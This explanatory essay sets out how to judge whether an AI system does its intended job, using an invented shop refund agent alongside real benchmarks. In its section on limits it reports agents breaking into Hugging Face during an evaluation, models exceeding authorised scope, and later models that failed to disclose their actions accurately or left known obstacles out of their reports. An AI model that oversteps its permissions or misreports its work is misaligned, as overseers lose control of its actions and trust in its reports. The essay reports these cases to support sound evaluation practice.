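# Judging whether an AI system does the job it was built for

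## What it means for an AI system to do its job

Judging an AI system by its function means comparing what it produces, on the work people give it, with what those people want from it. An AI system, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term, is a working application that combines one or more AI models, which do the predicting, classifying or generating, with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. Two people can watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it does its job, often because one is judging it by the contract and the other by what customers want.

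In this invented example, an online shop that sells household goods uses an AI agent to settle refund requests. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund rules, and then pays the refund, refuses it or hands the case to a member of staff.

### Intended function, specification, observed function

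The intended function of a system is what the people who build or deploy it want it to do, for whom and under what conditions. The shop wants to quickly refund customers it owes money, politely turn down other claims, and keep its staff free for unusual cases. The specification is the written statement of what the system must produce and which limits it must respect. The shop's specification is a few pages of refund rules, a list of permitted actions and a ban on sending money to any card except the card used for the purchase. The observed function is what the system does when somebody runs it.

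An AI agent's specification can differ from its intended function before anyone runs the agent. For example, the person who wrote a shop's refund rules might have been thinking of kettles and jackets, and required customers to return every item before the shop pays. If a glass vase arrives shattered, those rules require the customer to post the splinters to the warehouse, which nobody at the shop wants. Someone could have found this gap by reading the rules carefully.

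A refund agent's observed function can depart from its specification in a familiar way when the agent breaks a rule, such as by paying a customer who writes a moving message long after the return window has closed. Drift from the intended function is harder to notice when every reply complies with the rules. Suppose the agent keeps asking for one more photograph, which the rules permit, and a good share of customers give up. Over a season, the agent in effect wears down people with honest claims, and the managers may learn of it only from complaints.

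The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines performance by what the provider intends a system to do. Point 12 of the definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "intended purpose" as what the provider means people to use the system for, including the setting and conditions in which they are to use it. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer, such as the shop, uses the system under its own authority. Point 18 defines "performance" as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that a later amendment left both definitions unchanged. Intended function is slightly broader than the Act's intended purpose because it also includes what the deployer wants.

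Under point 12, evidence of a system's purpose includes sales material as well as instructions and technical documents. On a plain reading, a vendor who advertises an agent for "all refund claims" has widened what counts as its performance. The definition of performance also means that a measurable improvement may be irrelevant. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a dispute over two equally accurate face-recognition systems for airport border control. One returns results faster, and its vendor wants a much higher fee for it. The procurement officials answer that passengers are standing in a queue anyway, while the vendor cites its own index of "operational adequacy", which includes speed. Timing the two systems again would not settle the dispute, because the parties disagree about the function.

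### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definitions of both from ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management. NIST's glossary defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), validation is the same kind of confirmation, but for "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The *Singapore Consensus* phrases the two as questions for a builder, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation. A system can pass verification and fail validation if it meets its specified requirements but those requirements don't fit its intended use.

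Verification and validation require different knowledge. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing gives an example of each. A software provider verifies a system by checking that it meets the client's specifications, while an organisation validates a system it is buying by checking it against its own business needs. The refund agent's vendor could verify the agent in-house, using the shop's rules and some old requests. Validation takes somebody who knows what the shop sells, how its customers write and what happens in the week after Christmas. NIST notes that model developers understand the model but are unlikely to know how others will use it, while end users know their own requirements but lack the developers' technical insight.

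The vocabulary is less settled than the ISO wording suggests. The *Outline* uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term and "testing" for one method among several, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they tune a model during development, a sense of "validation" unrelated to fitness for use. When NIST published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it first asked readers to comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

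### The designer's function and the function in use

Systems also come to do jobs that nobody designed them for. On one family of views in the philosophy of artefacts, an artefact is what its original designer, inventor or builder intended it to be. Koslicki (2023) calls these views author-intention-based in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*. In *Produced to Use*, by contrast, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) argue that function cannot be the basis of an account of artefacts, and describe artefacts as objects embedded in "use plans", roughly the courses of action people follow to reach a goal with the object.

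The difference matters when people start using a system for something it wasn't designed to do. Say the shop's buyers start reading the refund agent's case notes to spot bad batches from suppliers. Settling refunds is the designer's function, and spotting bad batches is a function in use. The notes may be useless to the buyers, but that wouldn't make the agent a worse refund agent. Still, if the shop comes to rely on the notes for purchasing, it has good reason to evaluate them for that too.

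The word "malfunction" makes sense only relative to a function of one kind or the other. Lynne Rudder Baker's *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009) starts from the idea that people make technical artefacts to attain practical goals. Because people can fail to attain those goals, the idea of such an artefact already includes a distinction between proper performance and malfunction. A complete description of the refund agent's computation does not include that distinction. The steps that lead to paying a fraudster are as orderly as those that lead to paying the owner of a broken kettle. We can call the payment to the fraudster a malfunction only by referring to what somebody wanted. The same is true for researchers who define functionality by listing the ways it fails.

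Comparing a broken copy with a working one, as you might with two kettles of the same make, rarely helps with software. Every copy of the refund agent runs the same model with the same instructions, so a fault in one copy is usually in all of them.

### Why a general-purpose model has no single job

Some AI systems have a function that is clear from how their developers made them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) call these systems task-specific in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. For instance, the developer of a credit-scoring system trains it on some past loans with known outcomes, then checks its predictions on others. The obvious way to evaluate such a system is to measure how well it does the task it was trained for. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns by predicting missing or next words in enormous amounts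 of text. People then use it to draft legal documents, write children's stories or settle refunds, and these uses have no common purpose against which to grade it.

Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) accepts that such a model has a function, namely to produce text from prompts. Ferrario calls this the techno-function, meaning the technical capabilities its designers intended. He separates it from use-functions, which are what users can practically do with the system, and from social functions, which are roles such as "virtual therapist". But the techno-function is nearly useless for judging whether the model does its job, because the model almost never fails to perform it. For example, a model that writes a refund letter full of invented shop policy has still produced text from a prompt.

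A better reply is that the model's job is to be helpful, because developers train the finished model further to follow instructions and be helpful. This defines the job a little more narrowly, but a novelist may find it helpful when the model makes things up, and a customer asking for a refund will not. Wang and colleagues also say that this further training customises a model but leaves it general.

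Evaluators often test general capabilities such as reasoning instead of the job itself, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between those capabilities and success at particular real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the test questions seldom resemble the work and partly because prompting and other adaptations change how the same model behaves. A low enough score can still rule a job out, since a model that cannot follow a simple conditional rule will not settle refunds, but a high score doesn't establish that the model will do a particular job with its own rules and customers.

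A language model can therefore be judged at a job only once a deployer has given it one, as the shop does when it puts a model behind its refund page. The choice of function also has legal consequences. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as Wang and colleagues read it, a deployer who changes the purpose of a deployed system legally becomes a provider. The judgement applies to the model and its use together. If the shop picks a small, cheap model that cannot cope with its rules, the refund agent is poor at its job, but the same model may be perfectly good at summarising email.

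### Can, usually, every time, and usefully

"The agent works" can stand for at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

Strictly, one genuine success is enough to show that the system can settle a damaged-goods claim. Evaluators may use elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and budget so that a system shows what it can do. They may also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A few failures do not show that the system cannot do the task, since a better prompt might have turned them into successes.

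If we say the system usually settles such claims, we are stating a rate, and that rate means little unless it was measured on claims like the ones the shop receives. NIST likewise says that accuracy measurements should come with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

The claim that a system does its job every time is about reliability, which is how consistently the system succeeds when somebody repeats the same task or changes it slightly. NIST adopts the ISO definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. One measure of it is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. This can be low for an agent with an excellent pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A vendor's demonstration usually shows only that an agent can do the task, but a shop that will run the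 agent on every incoming request needs it to succeed close to every time.

None of these guarantees that a system is useful. If a clerk must reopen each case to check the agent's decision, and checking takes as long as deciding would have, even a flawless agent saves no time. An agent that often fails can still be useful if a person can quickly see whether its draft is right.

### One refund request, from task to score

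A task is a piece of assigned work with a stated goal and a way to tell whether the goal was reached. Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle leaks, that she has sent it back, and that she wants a refund. To turn this into a task, an evaluator writes down her message, the order record, the warehouse entry for the returned kettle, and the correct end state, in which the full price is back on the card used to buy the kettle and the customer has received a reply telling her so.

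The model is the trained component that reads this text and generates the next step. On its own it cannot look up an order. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control loop that turn the model into an agent. It supplies the shop's rules, passes the model's request for the order record to a database, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the case is closed. The evaluation harness is the software around the agent that sets up the tasks, runs the system and calls the grader. For the kettle case, it creates an imitation shop with one leaking kettle in it, so that no real money moves. It also keeps the log, the full record of what the agent received, did and produced.

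The grader is the program, model or person that determines whether the output passes. A short program can check that the right sum went to the right card. Grading the reply to the customer takes judgement, so a person or another model may grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the amount" and "promises nothing the rules forbid". The grader then gives a score, which here is a pass or a fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Whether a high benchmark score means that the agent is good at refunds depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a benchmark of a hundred refund requests for leaking kettles, all with paperwork in order, would mostly test how the agent handles requests with paperwork in order.

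The score still needs a baseline, the result of an alternative to compare it with. The alternative could be an experienced clerk or an agent that does nothing. The do-nothing agent is worth including because it correctly pays nothing on every claim the shop should refuse, so a grader that checks only payments will pass it on those claims.

Even a sound score usually measures only whether an output meets the specification. A quality-management glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency includes the caution that fulfilling requirements agreed with the customer does not necessarily ensure high customer satisfaction. An evaluator therefore has to judge both whether an output meets the specification and whether it serves the customer, because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If an agent follows a bad rule, the rule needs to be improved, and retraining the agent would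 be wasted effort. If an agent breaks a rule and the result is good, the rule may be too strict or the result may have been luck, and one satisfied customer is not enough to tell which.

| | Serves the purpose | Does not serve the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the specification** | The leaking kettle is back in the warehouse. The agent pays the full price to the card that paid and tells the customer. | A toaster's maker has recalled it as a fire risk. The return window has closed, so the agent refuses the refund, as the rules require. |
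| **Breaks the specification** | The agent refunds the shattered vase without waiting for the splinters, against the rule and just as the shop's manager would have done. | The agent pays for a parcel the customer never ordered, and sends the money to a card that appears nowhere in the shop's records. |

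## Stating the intended function before testing

The shop wants its refund agent to pay the customers it owes and keep staff free for unusual cases, but no test result could contradict that goal. If the agent refuses one in five customers who are owed refunds, its vendor can point to the other four. The vendor can also dismiss a high rate of handoffs to staff, even half of all requests, by calling those cases unusual. To learn anything from a test, the shop needs to write down, before anyone sees a result, a claim that could turn out to be false.

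### Is the task possible?

Some systems fail at jobs that no system could do, and discovering this before testing begins saves the most work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that AI's critics and regulators, like its sellers, often took for granted that deployed systems work. To show otherwise, they went through a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and its failure had caused the reported harm. They labelled each case with the cause of the failure, then merged the labels over several rounds into four groups.

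"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" lists failures because it finds none of the three definitions of functionality it considers adequate. It calls the dictionary's "fitness for a product's intended use" incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. It also rejects judging a product by its vendor's performance claims, since a product can meet the vendor's specifications without solving the buyer's problem. It considers "meeting stakeholder expectations" too broad because that mixes wider ethical concerns with performance. The objection to the dictionary definition seems overstated, because a product built for an impossible use is unfit for that use. But the definition doesn't address whether more work on the product would help.

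Raji and colleagues' first group is impossible tasks, where more work doesn't help. A task is conceptually impossible when what the system can observe has no plausible connection to what it must predict. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. A task is practically impossible when the connection may exist but nobody has usable data. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this category, because crime records depend on where police patrol and which victims come forward. They add that a task can be practically impossible for some developers and feasible for others.

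The refund agent could run into the same trouble. If the shop's policy were to refund "honest customers", the agent would have to judge honesty from a few lines of text. If the warehouse never logged the condition of returned jackets, the agent could not tell a worn jacket from an unworn one, though it might manage at a shop with better records. A stronger model would not fix this, because the information it needs was never recorded. Other failures come from a lack of skill. Raji and colleagues mention a language model in Google's search that answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of what not to do. A later model may well handle the word "not", so a failure like that does not prove the task is impossible.

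The other three groups cover tasks that somebody could, in principle, have done properly:

- **Engineering failures** happen while developers design and build the system. Idaho based a formula for disabled people's Medicaid assistance on historical records so faulty that the state had to throw out two-thirds of them.
- **Post-deployment failures** appear when a system meets conditions, attackers or users its developers did not plan for.
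- **Communication failures** are false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do. The startup ScaleFactor sold AI that would replace small firms' accountants, while, according to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

The groups overlap. IBM's attempt to support cancer treatment with AI appears under exaggerated claims and also under impossible tasks, the latter because American health records are fragmented and full of errors. Raji and colleagues picked cases in which something had gone wrong, so their collection shows how systems fail but not how often. All the cases also predate today's agents.

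### Writing a claim that can fail

The purpose of a test determines what the claim must contain. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* advises them to decide why they are testing before they choose or run anything, and then to define exactly what they want to measure, including what they will leave out. The shop wants to decide whether to let the agent settle requests unchecked. If it were choosing between two vendors instead, it would need to know which agent was better, and a test that ranked them correctly might be enough even if neither was good.

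The American counterpart to the guide is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and also begins with defining objectives and choosing benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it came out as a draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. No final version appears to have followed, although the Network already builds on the draft. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework likewise starts from an organisation's own objectives and tailors the assessment to them.

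The table sets out the shop's claim, with the results that would count against each part. The figures are invented, like the shop.

| Part of the claim | What the shop writes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| User and setting | Customers who write to the refund page, with the order and warehouse records the shop really keeps | The agent handles tidy messages but not the ones customers send |
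| Required output | The agent settles each request as the written policy requires, without staff | A wrongful refusal, a wrong sum, or an ordinary request handed to staff |
| Cases for a person | The agent passes on every request the policy reserves for staff | The agent settles a reserved case itself |
| Limit | The agent never pays outside the policy | One such payment |
| Threshold | The agent is right 95% of the time | A lower rate |
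| Decision | Whether the agent may settle requests with nobody checking | The shop would do the same whatever the result |

The claim should specify the user and setting because a system may work only on the inputs its designers had in mind. According to documents that Raji and colleagues cite, the Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. Poor photographs greatly raise the chance of a false match. A vendor's accuracy figure for good photographs would have been of little use to that department, even though it was true. The refund agent's customers will misremember order numbers and write about two purchases at once, so the claim has to cover those messages too.

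The required output needs a unit to be judged by, such as a sentence or a whole document. In 2018 Microsoft said its Chinese-to-English machine translation was as accurate as human translators. Outside researchers soon found that the claim did not hold when they compared whole documents, gave the judges the neighbouring sentences or used expert translators as the comparison. For the refund agent, the unit is a settled request, so an agent that picks the right rule but pays the wrong sum has got the request wrong.

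Which cases should go to a person depends partly on what the agent cannot know. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls on organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. At the shop, the cases reserved for staff might include a customer who reports a burn from a faulty kettle. Writing these cases down also prevents the agent from getting good results by handing over everything difficult, since the shop counts an ordinary request passed to staff as a failure.

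Handing a case over only helps if the person who receives it can act on it. When people in Idaho appealed against the state's assistance formula, the officials reviewing the appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its result. The shop should therefore make sure any clerk who receives a reserved case has the authority to pay it.

### Limits belong to the function

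The limits on an agent partly define its work, so they are not a separate safety matter to look at after finding out whether it can do the work. An agent that pays every disputed refund in a backlog closes all the cases, but the shop would not say it had done its job.

Raji and colleagues describe a British case in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition in 2015 to look for foreign students who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable", and the Home Office began to cancel the visas of people with invalid tests. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won. Raji and colleagues could not establish how the developers had tuned the system, but they conclude that its design did not guard against false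 accusations. A system can make such accusations and still meet a stated function of "find the cheats", because that statement sets no limit on them.

The Network gives a milder example of the same choice. An employer using software to screen job applicants may care most about recall, the share of qualified applicants that the software picks, or about precision, the share of its picks who are qualified. Raising one usually lowers the other, so the employer has to say before testing which matters more.

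With agents, the question is often what the system may do to reach its goal. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called it "extremely premature" to worry about people losing control of AI, arguing that a system has to work before it can work too well. By 2026 developers had agents that worked well enough to make limits on their actions urgent. After its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI designed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the released product, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A test of ability alone would miss this difference, because a model that stops and a model that breaks into something both fail to finish an impossible task.

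OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, lists staying within authorised scope among the launch's main safety results. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on this. OpenAI had designed it for more complex tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and that its reports to users also fell short.

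OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it dropped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether the models behave as intended, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

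That is awkward because poor reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Jain's remarks don't quantify the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. Outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met that standard or OpenAI accepted a lower one.

The shop can enforce some of its limits without relying on the agent's judgement. Raji and colleagues count missing safety features among engineering failures, citing a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that Nest Labs recalled in 2014. Its owner could silence it with a wave of the hand, but the company found in testing that other movements could switch it off too. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, so the detector needed another safeguard against being switched off by accident. The shop's payment software can provide a similar safeguard by rejecting any card except the one used for the purchase. It cannot determine whether a vase broke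 in the post or in the customer's home, so the shop still has to test how the agent handles that part of the limit.

### Setting the threshold before the test

Raji and colleagues argue that if a product does not work, there are no pros and cons to weigh and it should not be on the market. But most systems work some of the time, so somebody has to say how often is enough. The shop's 95% threshold allows up to fifty wrong decisions in every thousand requests. These can be wrongful refusals or needless handovers, which staff can correct if the customer complains, but not payments outside the policy, because the shop will seldom get the money back and fraudsters share methods that work.

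One bad payment is enough to refute the "never" in the limit, but no finite test can prove it. The threshold is a rate of 95%, which a single mistake doesn't disprove. Keeping the limit separate from the threshold also prevents a high average from excusing payments to a few fraudsters.

"Never" may be too strict. Experienced clerks presumably approve a bad refund request now and then, and the shop still offers refunds. It might reasonably tolerate a small rate of such mistakes from the agent too. But then it should write that rate into the claim about the agent and test the agent against the new version, which is different from relaxing the criterion after seeing the output.

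Suppose the agent scores slightly under 95%. The manager who commissioned it has promised a launch date and will find reasons why several of the failures were unfair. Some of those reasons may be good, since test items can be faulty. The vendor will offer other numbers, such as how fast the agent closes a case or how friendly its replies are, and with enough numbers to choose from, one is likely to look excellent. Everyone involved may be sincere, but if the threshold was written down before the test, anyone who now thinks 95% was the wrong figure has to argue it openly and explain why they thought otherwise a month earlier. A written threshold also protects the vendor, because a shop that no longer wants the agent cannot decide after a pass that it needed 98%.

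Developers should also state in advance the settings under which a system is supposed to meet its claim. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. On the default setting, the service falsely matched 28 members, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the software to report a match only at 95% or 99% confidence. But Raji and colleagues found that Amazon had used 80% or 85% in the blog posts and campaigns promoting the service, and had put the advice to raise the figure in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the setting. The stricter setting may well have been right for police work, but Amazon should have made it part of the claim when it was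 selling the service.

A shop that doesn't know what the agent can achieve can try it on one batch of old requests before setting the threshold for a test on different requests. The shop should still base the threshold mainly on how much harm the agent's mistakes would do, because a score of 80% in the trial doesn't show that 80% is good enough.

### Does the test measure the claim?

A precise claim about what a system does not help if the test measures something else. NIST lists construct validity among the open questions of AI measurement because claims about a capability, such as mathematical reasoning, often do not match what the benchmark measured.

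In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how common this is. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search of titles and abstracts. A language model cut those to 522, and 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task it set, the metric used to score answers, and the claims its creators made.

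The reviewers found at least one weakness in nearly all of the 445 articles. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their items from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

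The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most articles had only one main reviewer. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. But the reported share of real-world tasks is below 10%, and the reviewers would have to be badly wrong for the true share to be large.

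GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, shows how a decent test can be used to support too broad a claim. Its creators described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning". But a model also has to understand the story and get the arithmetic right, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of reasoning. A right answer can also mislead. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen the original ones in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, and that people who use the result as evidence of "logical reasoning" need to explain the connection.

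Their eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks are:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for models that have already seen the items.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

When people disagree about a concept, Bean and colleagues suggest also saying what does not count, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. For the shop, handing over an ordinary request would not count as settling it. They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite skill separately. The refund agent has to understand the message, find the order and apply the right rule, and a single pass rate doesn't show which of these it does badly. Incidental demands can also distort the measurement.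 Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required answers in a structured format, which some models have trouble producing. If the shop's test marks an agent down for a misplaced bracket in an otherwise correct decision, the score partly measures formatting.

The Network makes checking construct validity the third step, after settling the purpose and defining what to measure. Much of its checklist repeats Bean and colleagues almost word for word, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. It adds the useful question of whether the test should predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. The shop needs to predict an outcome. The guide leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to agents too.

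The Network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. The shop should watch for this while writing the claim. It wanted politeness from the start, but could leave it out simply because a program can't easily grade it. The claim in the table covers only decisions under the written policy, not the tone of the replies or whether rules like the one about the shattered vase are any good. The shop should list both exclusions next to the 95% so that nobody mistakes that figure for the share of satisfied customers.

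## Choosing the tasks and the comparison

The shop has a written claim that could turn out to be false, and it now needs refund requests to test it on. It also needs to know how an ordinary clerk and an agent with no skill would score on the same requests. A bad set of requests can make a capable agent look poor or a useless one look passable, and careful grading won't correct that.

### Drawing tasks from real work

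The shop draws 200 requests at random from last quarter's records (an invented number, like all the shop's figures), because requests that staff made up would probably be tidier than the ones customers send. Random selection keeps the manager from choosing memorable cases and the vendor from choosing ones the agent handles well. Each kind of request also appears in the sample about as often as customers send it, so the sample's pass rate is a fair estimate of the pass rate on all that quarter's requests.

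That estimate may not hold for the week after Christmas if last quarter ended in September. The records also leave out customers who gave up before sending anything. A kind of request that makes up one in a hundred cases will appear about twice among the 200, which is too few to show how the agent treats a practised fraudster or someone burned by a faulty kettle. The shop should collect extra requests of those kinds and report the results separately. If it mixed them into the 200, the pass rate would no longer describe the shop's ordinary business.

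A random draw also determines how hard the test is. If most refund requests are easy, most of the 200 will be too. That makes the set suitable for predicting how often the agent will succeed, but less useful for choosing between two good agents, because both will pass nearly everything. To compare them, the shop would need a second set with a larger share of difficult requests.

Before using an old request, the shop has to restore the file to how it was when the customer wrote, because the file now contains the clerk's decision and perhaps a note explaining it, which the agent could copy. Clerks make mistakes, so the clerk's decision can't serve as the correct answer. Two senior staff members could instead apply the written policy to each request independently, then discuss any disagreements. If the file doesn't contain enough information to decide, the right answer may be to ask the customer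 or hand the case over. The test should include these requests because the agent will meet them at work.

If an agent asks a question that nobody asked before, old records won't contain the answer. People who build tests for customer-service agents often solve this by having a second language model play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with the customers of an imitation shop or airline. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were unusually polite, and they made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

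A 9-point difference matters a great deal when the threshold is 95%. The shop could have staff play the customer in some of the 200 cases, using only the facts in the file, and see whether the agent does worse with them. The staff shouldn't all write alike, because the agents in the experiment succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with those of Standard American English.

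The vendor should not see the 200 requests before the test. Vendors tune their agents on whatever examples they have, and even an honest vendor who has seen a request may fix how the agent handles that request without improving the agent's responses to others.

### Work products and whole projects

Few published benchmarks use complete pieces of real work. Two such benchmarks came out in 2025, and they gave very different impressions of the same generation of models.

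In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used economic statistics to choose which occupations to cover. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them picked 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer and that account for the most wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any reference files and a finished product such as a report or a slide deck. At least three people reviewed every task. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and up to several weeks.

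Other experts from the same occupation grade the results. They read the request and rank two or more unlabelled products, one of them made by a human professional. One comparison takes over an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's product at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of seven models on a subset of 220 tasks, with 47.6%. An equally skilled human would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count towards the score. The blinding was imperfect, since the models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

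All seven models are now old. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that people commonly report newer results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. A GDPval-AA score above 47.6% therefore doesn't show progress on the original scale.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from freelance work. The researchers, mostly at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, posted jobs on the freelance platform Upwork and paid freelancers for samples of past work. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations, sound effects and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the mean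 was 28.9 hours.

Three evaluators compare an AI agent's files with a professional's and decide by majority vote whether the agent succeeded. It succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

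At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all projects fail.

The scores have risen quickly since. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the best result in July 2026 as 16.1%, so even the best agent failed on about five projects in six. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that agent was Anthropic's Fable 5, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that these newer models ran with stronger scaffolds, which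 may account for part of the increase.

### Near expert level on one test, poor on another

GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in 2025. Models looked close to matching professionals on GDPval and almost useless on the Remote Labor Index. Both sets of results can be right, because the benchmarks differ in several ways.

The most important difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval includes some design files and video, but many of its tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models were already good at making. The Remote Labor Index was designed to include less writing and programming than earlier benchmarks and more 3D modelling, video and other design work. The few projects on which agents succeeded in 2025 were mostly audio and image work, report writing and code for interactive charts.

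The projects are also longer and have more parts, and a failure in any part can make the whole project fail. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in only 35% of projects. An agent can therefore be good at most of the steps in a job and still rarely finish it.

The standards differ too, though less than they first seem to. Both benchmarks compare the model's work with a professional's, and both count a tie as a success. But an expert can prefer one of two reports without thinking that a client should pay for it as it stands, whereas evaluators for the Remote Labor Index have to consider whether a client should. It's hard to say how much this contributes, and finding out would require judging the same work both ways.

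Neither benchmark covers everything a worker does. In GDPval the request contains all the context, and the models did worse in an experiment that left some of it out. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) review these two benchmarks and a third in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

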